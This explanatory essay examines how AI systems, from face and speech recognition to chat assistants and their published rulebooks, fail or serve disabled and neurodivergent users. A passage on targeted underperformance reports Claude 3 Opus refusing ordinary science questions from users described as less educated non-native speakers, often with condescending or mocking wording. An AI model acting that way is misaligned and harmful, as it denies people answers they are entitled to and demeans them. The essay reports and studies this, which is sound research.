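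None of this shows that the product rejects people with facial differences more often. It reads coloured light from the screen reflected off the face, so it may well suit someone who cannot blink. But it could create other difficulties, since one person in the survey said that screen brightness hurt and burned their skin. A certifier could check whether the product rejects people with facial differences more often by running a subgroup audit that included enough of them.

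### Reading gender from a face

Companies have also sold software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram pictures, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender.

On average, the services correctly classified 98 per cent of people who used the tag for "woman" and the same share of those who used "man". The figure was 87 per cent for trans women and 71 per cent for trans men. It was zero for people who described themselves as agender, genderqueer or non-binary, because the services could label people only as male or female.

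More data might have narrowed the gap for trans men, but it could not have raised the zero, which came from the label scheme. A third label would not have solved the problem either, because a classifier cannot establish someone's gender from a photograph any more than the annotators could from street photographs.

Some companies later withdrew the feature. Google removed gender labels from its image-labelling service in February 2020. IBM left the general face-recognition business that June for broader reasons, including concerns about surveillance and racial profiling. In June 2022 Microsoft announced it would stop offering guesses about gender, age and emotional state. Amazon kept its binary classification but warned customers not to use it to determine a person's gender identity. The 2019 results describe products that have since changed or disappeared. The study was only one of several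 pressures on the companies.

### Stuttered and dysarthric speech

Many voice assistants also stop listening when they detect a pause, so someone who stutters may be cut off mid-request.

Researchers measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone who stutters says "call my my my mum". If the correct transcript is "call my mum", a program that writes down every repetition adds two extra words to a three-word transcript, so its error rate is 67 per cent. If the speaker wants the repetitions kept, the same output has no errors.

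Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, collected voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter. A consumer speech recogniser had a word error rate of 25.4 per cent. Changes to the system, including removing repetitions from the transcripts, reduced this to 9.9 per cent and reduced how often it cut speakers off by 79 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore came from settings that suited fluent speakers rather than from unintelligible speech.

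Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, and can result from Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or a stroke. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, teams built speech recognisers using recordings from more than 500 people with various speech disabilities. The best entry had a word error rate of 8.1 per cent. That would be good enough for many uses, but it is an average over people with mild and severe difficulties. A competition entry trained on such speech may also do much better than the recogniser in an ordinary phone.

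A transcription program can also invent words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. This happened more often when the speaker paused for longer, as people with aphasia tend to do. The tests date from 2023, so newer versions may do better. Such errors are especially harmful in a medical note or a police interview, because the reader has no sign that a fluent invented sentence is wrong.

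### People mistaken for machines

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out every square that contains a traffic light, to keep out automated programs. Blind people cannot solve a purely visual CAPTCHA, and Mahadevan lists CAPTCHAs among the barriers that exclude them from digital identity checks. The judgment also quotes a 2021 order in which the same court noted that India's website for booking Covid-19 vaccinations had no audio or text alternative to its visual CAPTCHA.

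Alternatives can also be hard to use. When Bigham and Cavender (2009) tested audio puzzles in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, blind participants solved only 43 per cent on the first try. The puzzles have changed since then, but in spoken versions, noise that makes the words harder for a program to recognise also makes them harder for a listener to understand.

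Machines have now largely undermined the usual defence of CAPTCHAs, which is that they stop machines even though they annoy some people. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, built a program that solved every image puzzle it encountered in one of Google's widely used systems. If programs can solve a puzzle that some humans cannot, making it harder will exclude more people without keeping the programs out. Many websites now also examine how a visitor moves the mouse or types, but this creates the risk that Guo and colleagues (2019) described for people who use screen readers or a single switch.

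AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Many look for predictable wording, which is also common in plain or formulaic human writing. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 per cent of them to AI. Detectors have changed since, and the study did not examine disability, but it shows that the method can be unreliable for a whole group of writers.

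There is less evidence about neurodivergent writers, such as autistic people. *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2024) describes Moira Olmsted, an autistic student who received a zero after a detector flagged her work. She said her autism made her writing formulaic. The university changed the grade, but her teacher warned that another flag would count as plagiarism. One case cannot establish that detectors flag autistic students more often than others.

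Bloomberg also tested two leading detectors on 500 application essays from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly flagged 1 to 2 per cent, or five to ten essays. That is too few to compare students with and without a particular condition. A low average is less reassuring for a student whose usual style triggers the software, because she could be falsely accused every time she hands in work.

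## The user described in alignment documents

When an AI-text detector flags a student's essay, she cannot look up the rule she broke, because the detector learned it from examples and nobody wrote it down. Chat assistants also learn from examples, but their developers publish rules. Anthropic released the constitution by Askell and Carlsmith on 21 January 2026. OpenAI published a new version of its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026, and Microsoft had published its own rulebook in September, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

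### A role in the conversation

Anthropic and OpenAI both define a user by role. Askell and Carlsmith define users as the people or AI agents who interact with Claude outside the system prompt, the instructions a business writes to set up its product. The business is called the "operator". One person can be an operator, a user or both, depending only on their role in the conversation. OpenAI's 2025 definition is much the same. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged.

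Defining users by their role does not exclude anyone because of their body, age or wording. Someone who picks words by moving her eyes becomes a user as soon as her message arrives, so the definition has no equivalent of the "void" class in nuScenes.

The definition works less well when somebody else does the typing. Suppose a carer writes that a disabled woman "wants to stop the new tablets". The carer is the user and the woman is a third party. Anthropic asks Claude to care about third parties' interests but to treat their instructions as information, not orders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives quoted text or images inside a message no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. A photograph of the woman pointing out her request on a symbol board therefore has less formal authority than the same request in typed words.

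The rule has a good purpose, which is to stop instructions hidden in a web page or picture from taking over the assistant. A carer can also get round it by adding "please do what she asks". But if the carer and the person they care for disagree, the assistant's only user is the carer, because only the carer can type.

### An adult stranger

Unless something suggests otherwise, Claude is supposed to treat a user as a "trusted adult member of the public", though not an unconditionally trusted one. Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own affairs, and warn against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults, but children may reach the model through other companies' products. Claude should adapt if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but should avoid assuming a user's age from inconclusive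 information.

OpenAI relies more on layers of defaults. The strongest rules bind everyone. Users can switch off weaker ones by asking, and context or a user's history can implicitly override the weakest, called guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its defaults would not work for all users. It kept them because a model cannot reliably work out every answer from general principles during a conversation, and because people find fixed defaults more predictable.

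Alignment documents mostly cover disabled people under general headings. Askell and Carlsmith include the safety of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh, and they rule out helping an operator discriminate illegally against users. OpenAI announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added guidance on context, human oversight, people's agency and social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), which lists no new section on accessibility. "Care", one of the five values that version is organised around, does include attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

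Adding a section on disability might not be an improvement. If it recommended literal answers for autistic users and simple words for people with learning disabilities, it would replace one typical person with several. General instructions to attend to the individual avoid this if the model can tell when someone differs from the default. OpenAI's definition of care also includes following relevant social norms, which could conflict with attending to the individual. For example, softening bad news is a norm in many places, but a person who takes words literally may miss the news.

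### One reply for everyone who might ask

An assistant usually cannot check who is writing. Askell and Carlsmith therefore suggest an exercise in which Claude imagines the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given context, and asks what way of responding would be best overall. One way to write this down is

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \sum_x P(x \mid m, c)\, U(r, x)$$

Here $m$ is the message, $c$ is the context, $P(x \mid m, c)$ is the share of such messages sent by people of type $x$, and $U(r, x)$ is how good reply $r$ is for the world when a person of type $x$ receives it. The constitution contains no formula, and the exercise it describes leaves room for judgement that a sum does not.

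The exercise makes most sense for dangerous requests. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to each ordinary person who asks, but one asker in a million would use it to do 10 million units of harm. The expected harm is about ten times the total benefit, so Claude should refuse everyone, including the 999,999 who meant no harm. Askell and Carlsmith accept this for some requests. They also accept that Claude should help with some tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because little harm could result.

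For wording, length and tone, a single best reply is only a stopgap until the assistant knows more about the person, because one user's long answer does not endanger anyone else. The formula uses clues about who is writing, since it counts only people who would send this message in this context, but clues about rare groups are weak. Suppose one user in a thousand relies on a communication aid, half of those users' messages are telegraphic, and so are 5 per cent of everyone else's. Then about 1 per cent of telegraphic messages come from people with communication aids. That is ten times their share of all users, but still far too few to change which reply is best on average.

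The average also doesn't show which users the errors affect. Suppose a default leads an assistant to misread 1 per cent of all messages. If the errors fell at random, someone who sent 20 messages a day would have one misread about every five days. If they all fell on the same 1 per cent of users, every message those people sent would be misread, and nobody else would notice a problem. The reward models described earlier have the same weakness when they learn from raters' average preferences, but a written exercise at least includes an instruction for the model to consider who else might be asking.

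Some default is unavoidable, because the first answer to a stranger has to have some length and tone, and a model that never guessed would have to ask everyone too many questions. But developers still have to justify the default they chose, since some alternatives would serve a small group much better while serving the majority almost as well.

### Six words from a speech device

For example, a woman with cerebral palsy might select words on a screen with her eyes, at about eight words a minute. She has back pain and spends 45 seconds writing an AI assistant the message "had 4 pain pill more ok". She has taken four tablets over the day and wants to know if she can take another.

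The same words could come from a child who has found a packet of tablets, from someone in distress who swallowed four at once, or from a tired adult typing with one thumb. An assistant that jumped to any one of these could do harm. Several of the published instructions would help her:

- Broken grammar is inconclusive evidence of age, so Anthropic's default of treating a user as an adult should hold.
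- Claude is meant to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". Her message contains no explicit question, so a strictly literal reader would have nothing to answer.
- OpenAI's October 2026 version warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The assistant should not decide that she really needs comforting and ignore the tablets.
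- The same version asks the model to cover the likely meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and to seek clarification as needed.

The last instruction is the right one here because the safe answer depends on the medicine and when she took it, but it also takes the most time for her. Answering "Can you tell me more about what you took and how you're feeling?" might take 12 words, which is 18 seconds of typing at 40 words a minute but a minute and a half at eight. The assistant could instead give the urgent advice at once, including when to call for help, and then offer numbered choices (1 for paracetamol, 2 for ibuprofen, 3 for something else) so that she could answer with one selection. This would also suit the child, the person in distress and the one-thumbed typist, so the better default has almost no downside.

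Other rules could mislead the assistant. Contextual cues override OpenAI's guidelines, and a terse message looks like a cue that the writer wants a terse reply. That inference is wrong for this woman, who writes little because each word takes effort. Reading takes her much less effort than writing, so she may prefer a full answer that saves her a second question.

Her pace may be misleading too. In 2025, OpenAI told its model to lean towards assuming that earlier context still matters when it is unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject, while considering cues such as the time between messages. If "ibuprofen" arrives four minutes after the question, a model might treat it as a new topic and describe the drug in general. Leaning towards earlier context helps her, but the time between messages is a cue better suited to people who type at an ordinary speed. The 2025 version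 also told the model to set aside an instruction that seems to be a mistake. Communication aids often suggest words, and a user can easily select the wrong one, so the assistant should quickly check an odd word before discarding anything.

She can prevent some of this by explaining how she communicates. OpenAI's new section on context covers how the model should handle what it learns about a user, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it for German readers. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, so it should not record a disability it only guessed from her grammar. Inferred preferences must not override her explicit instructions. Information suitable in a private reply may not belong in an email. In OpenAI's example, a draft to colleagues must not reveal a user's pregnancy. A draft to her employer should likewise not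 mention her speech device unless she wants it to.

The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This protects people from being stuck with a passing whim, but it also means that a user who wants a lasting change has to know to write "always". In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the user's explanation may drop out of what the model can see. OpenAI noted in 2025 that ChatGPT then keeps the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not know what it has cut.

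Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the *Model Spec* because their answers are obvious and so teach a model little about hard cases. A message like hers would make a better example because several of the instructions that apply to it conflict.

### Guessing who is under 18

Age is the only trait by which OpenAI sorts users with a learned classifier. In January 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active, how its use changes over time and the user's stated age. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter settings, which limit material such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI prefers the stricter settings.

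Software that identifies minors' accounts uses a threshold, so it can miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the software flags 90 of them along with 5 per cent of the 900 adult accounts. Of the 135 accounts it flags, 45, or a third, belong to adults. A higher threshold for flagging would catch fewer adults but miss more minors.

Disabled adults could be over-represented among the 45. Someone who does not work, or who relies on an afternoon support worker to set up the computer, may be online at the same hours as pupils. Testing this hypothesis would take a subgroup audit with enough disabled adults to estimate their error rate. Using signals from the conversation itself would add another risk. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it was developing software to spot subtle conversational signs that a user is underage, and short,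 simple sentences are an obvious candidate.

At launch, OpenAI let adults whom ChatGPT mistook for minors confirm their age through Persona, an outside identity company, with a selfie or an identity document. The selfie check relies on another learned classifier. People with facial differences have reported that face checks reject them, and someone who cannot hold her head still for a camera may have similar trouble. Only people who have an identity document and can photograph it can avoid this problem. The Supreme Court of India has ordered that a human officer must be able to overrule identity software, and that rule would be a useful model here.

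An adult user probably cannot establish her age by telling the assistant that she is 34. In 2025 OpenAI gave age as an example of a characteristic that can justify different rules at the "system" level, which users cannot override. A 14-year-old can also type "I am 34", so there is a reason not to rely on what users say. But an adult may then have to show her face or identity documents to discuss sex as an adult, and many disabled people already complain that others treat them like children.

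The case for erring towards caution is still strong. An adult who is given a child's settings notices and has a reason to complain, but a child who is given adult settings has no reason to report the mistake, which may also be much more harmful. However, a cautious threshold makes a workable appeal process more important because more adults will need to use it.

### Rules that people can read and dispute

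Like a detector, a written default is right for the common case and applies to strangers. Azar reports that Claude also learns the constitution partly from artificial examples. A phrase like "adult member of the public" takes on whatever meaning those examples give it. If nearly every adult in them writes fluent sentences, a model could learn to associate adulthood with fluency, even though nobody wrote such a rule.

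Alignment documents differ from a pedestrian detector in one important respect, because people can read them. Anyone can find the clause about time between messages and object to it, whereas nobody can find the line in a detector that excludes someone who rolls backwards. Constantin notes that OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the new version. Both companies have also given up copyright in their documents, so a disability organisation could rewrite a clause and publish its own version for other developers to use.

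A user can also correct an assistant on the spot. The woman with the speech device can write "I type with my eyes. Give full answers and ask yes-or-no questions." This takes her a minute and a half at eight words a minute. A pedestrian has no similar way to correct an approaching car. She can also ask the assistant why an answer took the form it did, and according to KIberblick, OpenAI wants its model to answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately.

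Correction has limits, however. It comes after the first reply, which may be the one that matters if the question is about medication. The user has to notice that something went wrong, which is hard if she has never seen the answer another user would get. She may also have to disclose a disability to a company. Correction is also work, and Tang and colleagues object to disabled people having to do this kind of work to repair a general system.

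The October 2026 revision also leaves less text to dispute, because OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America reports that style is now meant to adapt to what people prefer. If "people" means the person in the conversation, the change helps anyone whom the old guidance did not suit. If the model falls back on what most raters preferred, an unwritten average has replaced the written guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies moving away from detailed rules on the grounds that models need judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Unusual users create many such situations, so they are the most affected by whether the model uses good judgement or makes a confident guess.

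A clause also helps only as far as the model follows it. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found systematic gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behaviour. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI also runs its own tests, using prompts written for each part of the *Model Spec*. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each one. Another model then grades the replies using a short note on what counts as compliance. If a prompt asks for a haiku, for instance, a reply with anything beyond a single haiku fails.

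Tests like these can show whether a model obeys a clause when prompts are worded the way researchers and language models write. If none of the prompts resembles "had 4 pain pill more ok", a model could score well while misreading every message of that kind, much as a detector loses no points for missing people whom the annotators never labelled.

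## Tests of language models with disabled and neurodivergent people

People who build an assistant or write tests for it can include only the users they think of. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) asked 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who build human-like AI how they thought about their users. The participants worked on robots, chatbots, video games and assistive technology, and each gave two interviews and completed two surveys.

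### What builders count as human

Ten participants tried to make their systems seem human by personalising them, and seven by using natural language. One tried to avoid text-only communication, which they found "overly robotic". Another replaced a numerical scale with words because numbers felt "unnatural", and a third thought advice in a monotone would make a bot seem less human.

Rizvi and colleagues point out that many autistic people prefer text because it is clearer, and that autistic people are often compared to robots. A designer who avoids flat, literal replies can make a product worse for flat, literal people without implying that they are less human. Earlier research they cite found that autistic people tend to prefer robots and chatbots that seem less human.

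When the interviewers asked about neurodivergent users, 12 of the 16 participants had not considered what those users might need, though some of the 12 had already built in support for screen readers or colour blindness. One participant who is neurodivergent had no answer either. Others guessed. One said neurodivergent people need a robot to motivate them, and another suggested "extra persuasive intervention tools", though neither had studied such users. A participant whose team had designed for neurodivergent people said these users were unusually grateful that anyone had considered them.

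Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these attitudes are, and the researchers did not test the products. The interviews do show how an assumption about the typical case can end up in a product without anyone choosing it.

People often use "bias" to mean three different failures. An assistant may produce stereotyped content, such as a story that presents a blind woman as inspiring because she makes coffee. It may give some users worse service, such as a less accurate answer to the same question. Or it may misread how a person communicates, for example by assuming that a child wrote "had 4 pain pill more ok". Each failure needs its own test, since a model could write well about autism and still misread an autistic user.

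### Judging ableist remarks

Ableism is prejudice against disabled people. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models to rate the comments from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
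|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |

Three toxicity classifiers, which websites use to filter abuse, did much worse than the language models, giving the ableist comments average toxicity scores of only 3.3 to 4.0. The language models erred in different directions on ableism. Gemini gave the ableist comments much lower ratings than the disabled raters did (an effect size of 0.49, where 0.5 usually counts as large), and Claude gave them higher ratings (0.33).

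Averages also hide large disagreements about individual comments. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity score of 9.7, while GPT-4 gave it 3.8. Claude gave an ableism score of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave the comment 1.3. A filter that relied on such scores could delete disabled people's own campaigning.

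Some of the gap may arise because the researchers gave definitions of toxicity and ableism to the human raters but not to the models. They also found many of the comments by searching for posts complaining about ableism, so the collection favours remarks that somebody had already recognised as offensive.

Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They liked the short ones, but often found the explanations generic, clinical or judgemental.

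A later experiment had a more favourable result. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, showed 106 disabled people two sets of notes on ableist passages in short stories, one written by GPT-4o and one combining notes from disabled annotators. Participants at first believed both sets came from AI. They agreed with about 72 per cent of the notes in each set, but 44 per cent preferred GPT-4o's notes overall, 23 per cent preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

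Style explains part of this preference. The human set combined many people's remarks in summaries that GPT-4o drafted and the researchers corrected, so it may have read less smoothly than one writer's notes. GPT-4o also wrote the stories, and the researchers kept generating them until at least two of three disabled readers found ableism in each. The same model can therefore produce stereotyped content by default and identify it when asked.

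### Whose judgement counts

Both experiments combined the views of disabled people who often disagreed with each other. In the study by Smith and colleagues, annotators' Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 across seven groups.

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, a doctoral dissertation by Rizvi (2025), examines how annotators label sentences. In one study, annotators rated sentences on a scale, ranked them against each other, and answered questions. An algorithm turned the answers into a score. The annotators then met to repeat the tasks together and simplified the labels. The dissertation also presents AUTALIC, a collection of 2,400 Reddit sentences that nine trained annotators labelled for prejudice against autistic people. They could read the surrounding sentences, which may show that a seemingly neutral remark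 refers to the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

Even people who share a diagnosis may disagree about what is ableist. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, asked two autistic adults to label 100 AUTALIC sentences as ableist or not. The two adults disagreed on 52, about as many as if both had chosen labels at random. They later discussed the difficult cases and agreed on labels for them.

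The same researchers use a version of AUTALIC's labels that gives more weight to annotators who are autistic or have accepting attitudes towards autism. This stops a non-autistic majority from outvoting them. But each sentence still gets only one label, and a model that matches these labels perfectly will agree with some autistic people much more than with others.

### Advice for a user who says "I am autistic"

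Stereotypes can also affect advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave six models everyday dilemmas with two options, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest. Some versions added a statement that the user was autistic. The researchers collected 345,000 responses.

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline social invitations 74 per cent of the time if they said they were autistic and 16 per cent of the time if they did not. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice roughly 2.4 times as likely. Disclosure also made most models more likely to advise users to avoid confrontations, stick with familiar things and stay home instead of going on a date. It made little difference in scenarios about low intelligence, honesty or meanness.

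The researchers also tested what happened when users stated a stereotyped trait directly, such as "I have poor social skills". The resulting changes in advice correlated only weakly with those caused by disclosing autism, averaging between 0.01 and 0.33 for the six models. The models were therefore not simply treating "autistic" as a synonym for "introverted" or "obsessive".

Whether the cautious advice is a fault depends on the person, since a tired user may be right to skip the drinks. Of eleven autistic adults who saw examples, some found the advice supportive and others found it infantilising. One said it read like "neurotypical advice for autistics". The weakness is that a single word shifted the advice in the same direction for everyone who used it, although autistic people differ greatly in how much company they want.

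Models also tend to sound too cheerful when they write as disabled people. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compared model-written posts with real ones from Reddit. Gemini 1.5 Flash, posing as an autistic user, praised "unique perspectives and talents", while a real autistic user described being constantly close to a meltdown.

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 24 questions and four invented user profiles, covering autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. It measured how far answers encouraged masking, which means hiding neurodivergent traits to seem typical. Masking can harm a person's mental health. Some questions invited such advice by asking how to act more "normal". The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 (no encouragement) to 4.

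| Information given to the model | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| User's profile | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Profile and instructions on how to adapt | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The profile alone made words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" more than 75 per cent rarer in the models' writing, but it hardly changed how much the models encouraged masking. The fall in the last row is less impressive because one of the instructions told the models not to recommend masking. The scores were also low to begin with, other language models assigned them, and no neurodivergent people took part.

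### Worse answers to the same question

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested more directly how well models serve different users. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each question. The questions stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the biography.

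All three models gave fewer correct answers about misconceptions when the biography described a user with little education or a non-native English speaker. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users, but GPT-4's showed no statistically significant drop.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions asked without a biography. It told one user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences". The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44 per cent of its refusals to less educated users and in less than 1 per cent of those to highly educated users. The other two models did not show this pattern of refusals.

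The biographies were often caricatures, and few people give a biography before asking a science question. The three models are also old, with none newer than 2024, though MIT News' *Study* describes the findings as applying to leading AI models. The refusals and the mockery are evidence about one model from that period.

In a much larger test from September 2026, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*) changed the wording of requests instead of describing the user. They took writing requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, used a language model to translate each into English at several levels of English skill, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. They scored the requests from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and spelling. Another model then graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a clean translation to judge what the person had wanted.

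Each extra point a request received for a quality raised the answer's grade by 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the quality. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 higher. If each point adds the same amount, moving from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential quality would raise the grade by about 0.4, roughly as much as using a model 100 times larger.

Part of this loss may be unavoidable. The content score reflects how fully a writer develops an idea, so a request with a low score may simply give the model less information. But spelling, punctuation and capitalisation, which the researchers scored together, also had one of the larger effects, and most spelling mistakes do not hide what a person wants. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the flow of ideas. The models rarely copied such mistakes into their answers.

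Neither experiment involved disabled people. *AccessEval* (2025) comes closer by comparing neutral questions with versions that mention a disability. Answer quality, as graded by a language model, fell by about 42 per cent for questions that mentioned mobility or hearing impairments and by 37 per cent for those that mentioned vision impairments. These figures do not separate unequal treatment from the added difficulty of the questions, since a question about travelling with a wheelchair requires knowledge that a general travel question does not.

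### Messages that few people write

There is much less evidence about whether models understand unusual ways of communicating. The test by Zhou and colleagues would not have included a six-word question about painkillers from the woman who writes with her eyes. They removed the shortest 5 per cent of requests and most of those under 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and kept only writing tasks and only the first message of each conversation.

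Learner's English is also a poor substitute for messages from a communication aid. A learner may lack the English words for what they want to say, while someone who selects words with her eyes may know the words but leave most of them out. A model could interpret one kind of message well and the other badly.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes a similar gap, with surprisingly little research on how autistic people write, because most studies of autistic language concern children and speech. Without this research, researchers can't easily write realistic test messages, and asking a language model to imitate an autistic writer would bring back the stereotypes. In the preface to the dissertation, Rizvi, who is neurodivergent, describes writing more simply to sound "human" in case a detector mistakes the text for AI.

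Rizvi and colleagues came closest to testing whether language models misunderstand what autistic people write. They asked models to rewrite Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person and once as a non-autistic person. Most models produced nearly the same text both times. Mistral NeMo often wrote only the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version. This is evidence that small models imitate autistic writers badly, but it doesn't show whether they misunderstand them.

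### White canes and other objects

Many blind people use AI to describe photographs, so an assistant that doesn't recognise their belongings serves them badly. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The table shows how often these versions correctly identified objects in one collection of pictures taken by blind people.

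| Type of object | Object on its own | Object among clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to disability | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Related to disability | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Related only to disability | 36.5% | 22.6% |

Clutter lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points for ordinary objects and 16 for disability-related ones. Tang and colleagues list white canes among the objects such models fail to recognise. Accuracy was also 15 points lower on blind people's pictures than on pictures from the web. This gap ranged from 7 to 23 points and was smaller for larger models, but none of the 25 models closed it.

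These models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's assistants describe images far better. The results are a good reason to test a current assistant on images of white canes and braille devices, but they don't show how well it would do.

### What users gain

Disabled people also report large benefits from general assistants. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government, summarises several studies. Blind people used assistants to find information, create content, take over demanding tasks and get advice about clothes. Users of communication aids found AI helpful for entering text. The woman who writes eight words a minute needs five minutes to write a 40-word email. If an assistant can expand a six-word note into that email, she needs 45 seconds to write the note, plus the time to check the result.

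Autistic people have found AI assistants useful for making sense of other people. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes an earlier messaging app with a built-in language model that autistic users found convenient for clarifying what a message meant. In another study, which Wohn and colleagues summarise, autistic workers preferred a chatbot to a human adviser for questions about communication at work. They liked its structured answers and earnest tone. Professionals who reviewed the advice were less satisfied, because some of it was misleading or seemed to assume a non-autistic point of view.

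These studies mostly record the experience of people who chose to use an assistant, so they probably miss those who tried one and gave up. Satisfaction is also a weak measure of accuracy, especially for a blind user who cannot compare a description with the picture. An assistant's usefulness depends on what the person could do without it, so someone can gain more from one than most users do and still get worse answers than other people.

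### Tracing the cause

Several researchers suspect that preference training contributes to these differences in how models answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their beliefs, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated.

In their rewriting study, Rizvi and colleagues make the stronger claim that current alignment training causes models to fail when they write as autistic people. They base this on the finding that the kind of failure varied more with a model's training than with its size. But the models also came from different companies and learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of alignment training. Dolphin Mistral, which its developers had tuned to remove restrictions, also failed, by inventing stereotyped content.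 The measured difference was also small, with the non-autistic versions scoring only 0.02 higher than the autistic versions on a 0-to-1 scale of wording shared with the original sentences.

None of these experiments traces a failure to an alignment document. Gupta and Buryi showed that written instructions can change a model's advice, but they put the instructions in the conversation, not in training. A developer could train two copies of a model, with and without a clause about unusual communication, and give both the same real messages from people who use communication aids. Testing a model just before and just after preference training would show whether that stage makes it misread such messages more often. Outsiders can run this test on the few models whose developers publish both versions.

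## Trials of remedies

Trying a remedy can test an explanation of why a system fails. If a speech recogniser performs poorly for people with dysarthria because it learned from too little speech like theirs, adding such speech should reduce its errors for them, while adding more speech from typical speakers should not. A thorough trial would also measure how the change affects other speakers, but few trials have done so.

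### Recordings of impaired speech

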